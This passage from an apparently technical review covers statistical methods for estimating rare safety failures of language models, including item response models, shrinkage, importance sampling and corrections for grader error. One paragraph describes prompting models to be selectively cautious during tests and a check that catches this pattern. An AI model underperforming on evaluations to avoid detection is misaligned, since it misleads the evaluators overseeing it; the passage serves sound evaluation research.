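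If a very safe model passes every item, its estimated ability depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model passes ten items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. Its most probable ability is 1.5 under a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 2.2 if the standard deviation is 2. The wider prior lowers the predicted rate of a rare failure nearly threefold from the same responses.

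Spagliardi and colleagues present the spread of abilities among very safe models as an advantage. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This spread may be partly real, since it matters which items a model fails. But a score of 0.999 on 1,000 items rests on a single failure, so the true failure rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and a finer ability scale does not remove that uncertainty.

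### How much depends on the assumed curve

IRT can still produce an estimate for a failure that never occurred, by extending the curve beyond the data. Suppose a model's ability is 6 above an item's difficulty and the discrimination is 1.5. The failure rate is then

1/(1 + exp(1.5 × 6)) = 1/(1 + e^9) ≈ 1.2 in 10,000.

The estimate also looks precise, though it uses none of this model's responses to the item in question. If ten other well-matched items fix the model's ability to within a standard error of 0.42, the 95% interval for this rate extends by a factor of about 3.5 in each direction. Direct sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match that. The item's difficulty was estimated from much weaker models, which did fail it, and the rest of the estimate comes from the curve.

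The cumulative normal curve, the older alternative to the logistic curve, would have fitted the same data. After rescaling, the two never differ by more than one percentage point. The table compares their failure rates at a discrimination of 1.5.

| Ability minus difficulty | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 18% | 19% | 1 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 1.2 |
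| 3 | 1.1% | 0.41% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.021% | 12 |
| 6 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 6 in 100 million | 2,000 |

With 192 responses per item, an evaluator could hardly detect a difference of one percentage point, and most of those responses come from models near the middle of the curve. The data therefore can't show which of the two rates in the last row is more accurate, even though one is 2,000 times the other.

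Very able models may also make occasional accidental mistakes, which Land and Bikel allow for by using a four-parameter curve with a ceiling below 1. If the ceiling is 0.9999, the failure rate never falls below 1 in 10,000, however high the ability. At a gap of 10, the ordinary logistic curve gives about 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times lower. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that curves with a ceiling never did better on their statistical criteria. But the fitting procedure had trouble with up to 5,000 parameters and only about 170 models, and so few responses per item could not distinguish a ceiling of 0.9999 from 1.

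Errors in the discrimination also have a larger effect in the tail, because the model multiplies discrimination by the gap. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model separately to two halves of their cohort, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept 28% of their discrimination in the other. Priors raised this to 68%. If the true discrimination in the example were 68% of the fitted 1.5, the failure rate at a gap of 6 would be 2.2 in 1,000, about 18 times the predicted rate.

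### Sharing information across cells

Hierarchical models apply a similar idea to a single model's results. They treat the cells as related, so runs in one cell also inform the estimates for others. This is attractive on a large grid, where most cells get only a run or two.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group. The framework assumes that each group's log-odds of success come from a normal distribution with a common mean and a spread estimated partly from the data. This pulls estimates for groups with few results towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Under the prior, the two groups would differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, but the data,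 with 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning responses, easily outweighed it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST summarises in its *New Report*, recommends related statistical models. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach gave estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions that were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which helps evaluators decide how often to repeat each question. NIST notes that the approach relies on more assumptions and that the benefit depends on the statistical model being "well specified". Evaluators can partly check those assumptions when there are plenty of right and wrong answers, but two failures in 20,000 runs give them almost no evidence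 to check against.

An earlier method, PromptEval, is closer to a condition grid. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to one model at a time, treating prompt templates as the test-takers. It models the log-odds of a correct answer as the template's quality minus the question's difficulty. With 200 responses, about 1% of all combinations, the method accurately estimated the median template's score. The scores of the best and worst templates were usually hard to estimate and needed more responses. The proof that the estimates converge assumes that the formula is correct, which rules out templates that are bad only for certain questions.

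#### The running grid under an additive model

Extending that formula to the running grid gives an additive model:

log-odds of failure = baseline + language effect + system-prompt effect + topic effect + format effect.

This replaces 10,000 separate rates with 37 free parameters, but it has no term for the combination that causes the failures. The table shows what it would estimate, in failures per 100,000 runs. The last column assumes the evaluator runs each cell twice, sees two failures (both in bad cells), and uses shrinkage with a standard deviation of 1 for each set of effects.

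| Bad ingredients in the cell | Cells | True rate | Additive model, unlimited data | Additive model with shrinkage, 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 360 |
| Two | 270 | 1 | 85 | 81 |
| One | 2,430 | 1 | 0.8 | 18 |
| None | 7,290 | 1 | 0.007 | 4 |

With unlimited data, the additive model's estimate for the bad cells is close to their true failure rate of 10%. Effects that add on the log-odds scale multiply the failure rate when failures are rare, so three large effects together can produce a rate that high. However, the model overestimates the failure rate by a factor of 85 in cells with two bad ingredients and underestimates it by a factor of more than 100 in cells with none.

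With a realistic budget, the estimate for the bad cells is 0.36%, about 28 times too low. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the scale of the priors in the *HiBayES* examples, the estimate would be about 1.1 in 10,000, close to the rate in the average cell. Those priors suit scores such as 47% and 84%, but a bad cell on the running grid differs from an ordinary one by 9.3 on the log-odds scale, or 93 of these standard deviations.

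If there were a second bad combination, with a different language, system prompt and topic, the additive model would get the rates wrong even with unlimited data. The languages, prompts and topics from the two bad combinations can be combined in eight ways, and only the original two are bad. The model would give all eight a rate of about 2.3%, which is four times too low for the bad combinations and 2,300 times too high for the other six.

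The evaluator can instead give each of the 1,000 combinations of language, system prompt and topic its own rate, but shrinkage toward the average can then hide the bad one. Suppose the bad combination fails in 2 of its 20 runs, an observed rate of 10%. If the model assumes that the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average rate of 1 in 10,000, it estimates this combination's rate at about 7 in 10,000. On the running grid, that is more than 100 times too low, although it would be the best guess if the assumption were true. A prior that allows for a few extreme combinations would do better, but the evaluator would have to choose how extreme they could be before seeing them.

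Hierarchical models can also distort the overall rate. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a survey in which 77 of 4,799 Melbourne blood donors tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The estimated share of people with antibodies kept falling as they added factors such as postcode and age group to the model. Even the model's prediction of the rate in the sample itself fell, though adding factors should hardly change it. Using simulations, they traced the trend to priors that looked weak but pooled the cells more strongly as they added factors, and to the effect of this pooling on the antibody test's estimated error rate. Positive results were about 150 times as common in that survey as failures are on the running grid, so an evaluator working with the grid would have much less data to counteract the priors.

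### Ranking, screening and choosing where to sample

Item response models are useful when the evaluator needs to rank language models rather than estimate a rate. A developer can use a short adaptive test to compare many versions of a model during training and save the large random samples for the few versions that matter. Small differences still need care, because *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that IRT-based tests estimated average scores well but had extra variance that made comparisons between models less reliable.

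IRT can also flag suspect results. If a model fails easy items but passes hard ones, its response pattern is improbable at any ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models unusually cautious during a test, either on all requests or only on some. A check for improbable patterns caught 80% to 100% of the selective cases, depending on the prompt, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It missed most cases where the model was more cautious on every request, because that pattern looks like higher ability. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those. The researchers did not test models trained to evade such checks.

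For rare failures, item response theory is most useful for choosing where to sample. In the shrinkage example, the estimate for the bad combination was far too low, but it was still the highest on the grid. If the models share weaknesses, results from other models could rank the combinations similarly before the evaluator has seen any failures. The evaluator can then use the predicted rates to set the sampling probabilities and leave those rates out of the final estimate.

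Suppose the evaluator uses the predictions to pick out 1,000 suspicious cells, then draws half of the 20,000 runs from those cells and half from the whole grid. If all ten bad cells are among the 1,000, the expected number of failures in bad cells rises from 2 to 11, and with the usual importance weights the variance of the grid-rate estimate falls to a third of that for random sampling. If the predictions miss all ten, the variance doubles, but the estimate remains unbiased. With this design, a wrong curve or prior makes the estimate somewhat less precise, whereas an estimate read directly off the curve could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

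## What if the grader errs more often than the model fails?

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can raise more false alarms than there are failures.

Suppose the grader misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of all other responses (called harmless below). In 20,000 random runs on the running grid, it flags about 2 real failures and 20 harmless responses. The reported rate is

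0.9 × 0.00011 + 0.001 × 0.99989 ≈ 0.0011,

which is ten times the true rate. The exact interval for 22 flags is 69 to 167 per 100,000, well above the true 11, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

Missed failures lower the estimate by 10%, whatever the failure rate is, but false alarms add about 100 apparent failures per 100,000 responses even if the model never fails. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The grader labels 99.9% of responses correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, because only 1 in 10,000 responses is a failure.

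### How often graders are wrong

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the grader used in *AI Security Leaderboard* against 600 human labels. It agreed with 89.0% of them but missed 23.6% of the true failures. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses in one subject area and under 3% in the others. Even a 1% false-positive rate would be about 90 times the failure rate on the running grid.

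*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on harder material, using 6,642 responses that an automatic grader called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, many of them after attempts to get around a model's training. Human labellers found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance. Graders would probably do better on ordinary text, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in this set. The researchers did not label unflagged responses because of the cost, so the study can't show how many failures StrongREJECT missed.

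Angell and colleagues used the same grader when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, a request that never drew a harmful response would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Grading error alone may therefore explain why they counted some requests as drawing a harmful response, and they acknowledge this possible problem.

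A grader with a stricter standard for flagging responses raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran two graders on the same 4 million responses from a small open model to harmful requests, then labelled 500 responses by hand and set aside 37 unclear ones. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of all responses, and 14% of its flags were correct. HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Weighting the hand labels by the size of each group gives false-positive rates of about 3.9% and 0.06%. But of the harmful responses that at least one grader flagged, Granite Guardian caught 85% and HarmBench's classifier caught 30%. On the 20 requests that the model resisted best, Biroli confirmed 2 of the 97 flags that Granite Guardian alone raised, so almost all of the measured failure rate there was grading error.

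High agreement between graders can also hide missed failures. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 responses and instructions, and the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, the reference grader found 128 compliant responses and one small grader found none, yet the two agreed on 78.0% of responses because most were clear refusals. The small graders tended to label harmful answers as evasive when the answers were presented as fiction or history.

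Asking each small grader three times and taking a majority vote changed its count by at most three responses, so repetition does not remove this kind of error. Bin Safi recommends publishing the count for every label, since a zero beside hundreds of "evasive" labels is suspicious. This check is less useful for rare failures, because an evaluator expects a count near zero from a safe model.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

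If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let s be the share of failures that the grader catches, f its false-positive rate and r the rate it reports. Then r = s·p + f·(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. With 22 flags in 20,000 runs, it gives (0.0011 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 11 per 100,000, which is correct. However, the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one can change the result a lot. Even if s and f are known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags leaves an interval of 0 to 74 per 100,000.

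In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f from responses that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless responses and failures with human labels. Suppose the grader flagged 10 of 10,000 harmless responses and caught 90 of 100 failures. In units of 10⁻⁸, the three terms in the square brackets are 5.5, 10 and 0.001. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate is the largest part, and uncertainty about missed failures hardly matters. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, is 0 to 101 per 100,000. After more than 10,000 human labels, the evaluator still can't rule out a rate of zero.

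This interval had close to 95% coverage in their simulations, but the lowest nonzero true rate they tried was 5%. They also worked out when the correction is more precise than counting failures directly from the same human labels. For the grader in this example, the failure rate would have to be at least 1.4 times the false-positive rate, even with unlimited machine-graded runs. On the running grid, the failure rate is about a ninth of the false-positive rate, so counting failures directly is more precise.

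Correcting for grader errors can produce a negative failure rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because the false-positive rate was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a false-positive rate of 3.2% from 94 labels and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is lower. No formula can recover failures when the grader flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch in which the grader had found none.

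The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the test responses as on the calibration responses. If its false-positive rate on the test responses were 1.2 in 1,000 instead of 1.0, the corrected estimate would average 33 per 100,000, three times the true rate. If it were 0.8 in 1,000, the estimate would average −11 per 100,000.

Larger mismatches occur in practice. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that their combined graders missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. But the benchmark's unsafe rate for ordinary prompts was only 11.08%, which would be impossible if the graders flagged 37.9% of all safe responses. Using these error rates to correct the 11.08% would give a failure rate far below zero. The responses used to measure the error rates were probably harder to grade than most.

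*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's error rates can also change with the model under test. On the same biology questions, one grader's s − f was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Such a mismatch causes an error that grows as 1/(s − f), and in Fiedler's tests it sometimes made the worse model look better with apparently high confidence.

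An evaluator may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into a maximum number of flags, allowing for uncertainty in s and f. With the calibration data above and a limit of 1 in 1,000, a model passes if it gets at most 23 flags. The model on the running grid averages 22 flags, so it would fail this test about four times in ten, even though its true failure rate is a ninth of the limit. With a perfect grader, it would almost always pass.

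*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses limits on the grader's error rates, which reduces the variance but adds a small bias. For rare failures, the limits have to be very tight. If the evaluator knows only that the false-positive rate f is between 0.5 and 1.5 in 1,000, any true failure rate from 0 to 0.67 in 1,000 is consistent with the reported 1.1 in 1,000, however many runs there are.

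### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

Human review of every flag takes little time when flags are rare. On the running grid, a person reads 22 flagged responses and confirms about two failures. The exact interval for the rate of failures that the grader catches is then 1.2 to 36 per 100,000. The lower end is also a valid lower limit on the full failure rate, because missed failures can only raise that rate. An upper limit on the full rate requires an assumption about how many failures the grader misses. If the grader catches at least 80% of failures, the upper limit rises from 36 to 45 per 100,000.

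The reviewers must be accurate too. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the 20 false alarms, they add about one failure to the two real ones. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of human labellers agreed on 85% of responses in one set and 79% in the other.

The evaluator can look for missed failures without assuming anything about the grader by having people label a random sample of the unflagged responses. But missed failures are even rarer than failures overall, at about 1.1 per 100,000 runs here. If people label 1,000 responses and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 per 100,000. Lowering that limit to 11 per 100,000 would take about 27,000 labels, which is more than the number of runs in the study.

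An estimated failure count can depend heavily on a few labels, as Biroli's audit shows. Both graders had passed about 3.8 million responses, and 3 of the 96 that Biroli checked were harmful. At that rate, the graders missed about 119,000 failures, compared with about 29,000 failures among the flagged responses. Three labels therefore account for 80% of the estimated total, and the 95% interval for the missed failures runs from about 41,000 to 336,000.

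### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a few human labels to correct the average of many machine labels. With n machine-graded responses and m others that have both kinds of label, the estimate is

(average machine label on the n) − (average of machine label minus human label on the m).

PPI is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the m responses are a random sample of those under test. Lee and colleagues point out that the calibration set for the Rogan–Gladen correction can contain extra failures, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Such a set would bias PPI, although Zrnic and Candès's active method, described earlier, relaxes the requirement of a random sample.

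Suppose people label a random 2,000 of the 20,000 runs on the running grid. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula for PPI. By that formula, the PPI estimate has about ten times the variance of an estimate from the 2,000 human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms add more noise than the extra runs remove. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best λ is about 0.08, so the machine labels have little effect on the estimate, and the variance is only 7% lower than with human labels alone.

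The usual intervals for PPI and PPI++ use a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few events. There is a 13% chance that the 2,000 labelled runs contain no grading errors, in which case PPI makes no correction and its interval is almost always too high. There is an 80% chance that the labelled runs contain no failures. PPI++ then sets λ to zero, and its estimated failure rate and the width of its interval are also zero.

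For rare failures, it is better to use the same 2,000 human labels to check all 22 flagged responses and 1,978 of the unflagged ones. Adding the two estimated rates gives an estimate with about a fifth of the variance of one based on 2,000 randomly chosen runs. But 98% of the time the audit of unflagged responses will find no missed failures, so a valid upper limit has to remain high.

| Method | Human labels | Typical 95% interval per 100,000 | Main assumption |
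|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 69 to 167 | The grader makes no mistakes |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10,100 | 0 to 101 | Error rates are the same in calibration and test |
| Review of every flag | 22 | 1.2 to 36 | The grader misses no failures |
| Review of every flag, plus audit | 2,000 | 1.2 to 262 | The audit sample is random |
| PPI | 2,000 | 0 to 158 | The labelled sample is random and the normal approximation holds |
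| Human labels alone | 2,000 | 0 to 184 | The labelled sample is random |

All the methods that use human labels also assume the labels are correct. The intervals in the fourth and last rows have guaranteed coverage under the stated assumptions. PPI's interval is narrower than the one for human labels alone only because it relies on the normal approximation.

### Wrong labels with large weights

Importance sampling does not remove false alarms, because it estimates how often the grader flags responses. In the mixture that draws half its 20,000 runs from the ten bad cells and half from the whole grid, the grader correctly flags about 900 failures in the bad cells. Each has a weight of 0.002, so together they contribute 9 per 100,000 to the estimate. The grader also wrongly flags about ten harmless responses in ordinary cells. Each of these has a weight of 2, so together they contribute 100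 per 100,000.

The evaluator can fix most of this by reviewing the flags with the largest weights first. Checking the ten or so with a weight of 2 removes nearly all the false-alarm error, so the other 900 barely need checking. An audit of unflagged responses should likewise sample those with large weights more often, again with known probabilities.

Reweighting responses from an altered copy of the model is even more sensitive to grader errors. In the earlier example, the original fails once in 10,000 responses and the copy half the time, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. The copy's harmless responses have an average weight of about 2, because the original writes them more often. Among 500 responses from the copy, the 250 failures have a total weight of 0.05. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response with a weight of 2, the estimate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 41 in 10,000.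 A grader with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 250 harmless responses.

Grader errors have less effect on extrapolation from amplified failure rates, because failures are common where the evaluator grades them. In the password test by Reichherzer and colleagues, one false alarm added to the 124 amplified failures would have raised the measured rate by less than 1%. It would also have affected the estimated slope. If the log-probability of that harmless response changed by 5 less per unit of amplification than the failures' log-probabilities did, the failure rate estimated at 5.5 fewer units of amplification would be about a quarter too high.

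Both methods need a grader that works on the altered model's text, and calibrating the grader on ordinary responses may not show whether it does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy depended on both the model and how the researchers had provoked it. If a grader catches 90% of the original model's failures but only 60% of the altered model's, an evaluator who corrects for the 90% rate will get an estimate a third too low. The calibration set should therefore include responses from the altered model, especially harmless ones with large weights. Reichherzer and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing coding failures that a parser or an automatic test could recognise, but there is no equally simple test for harmful advice.
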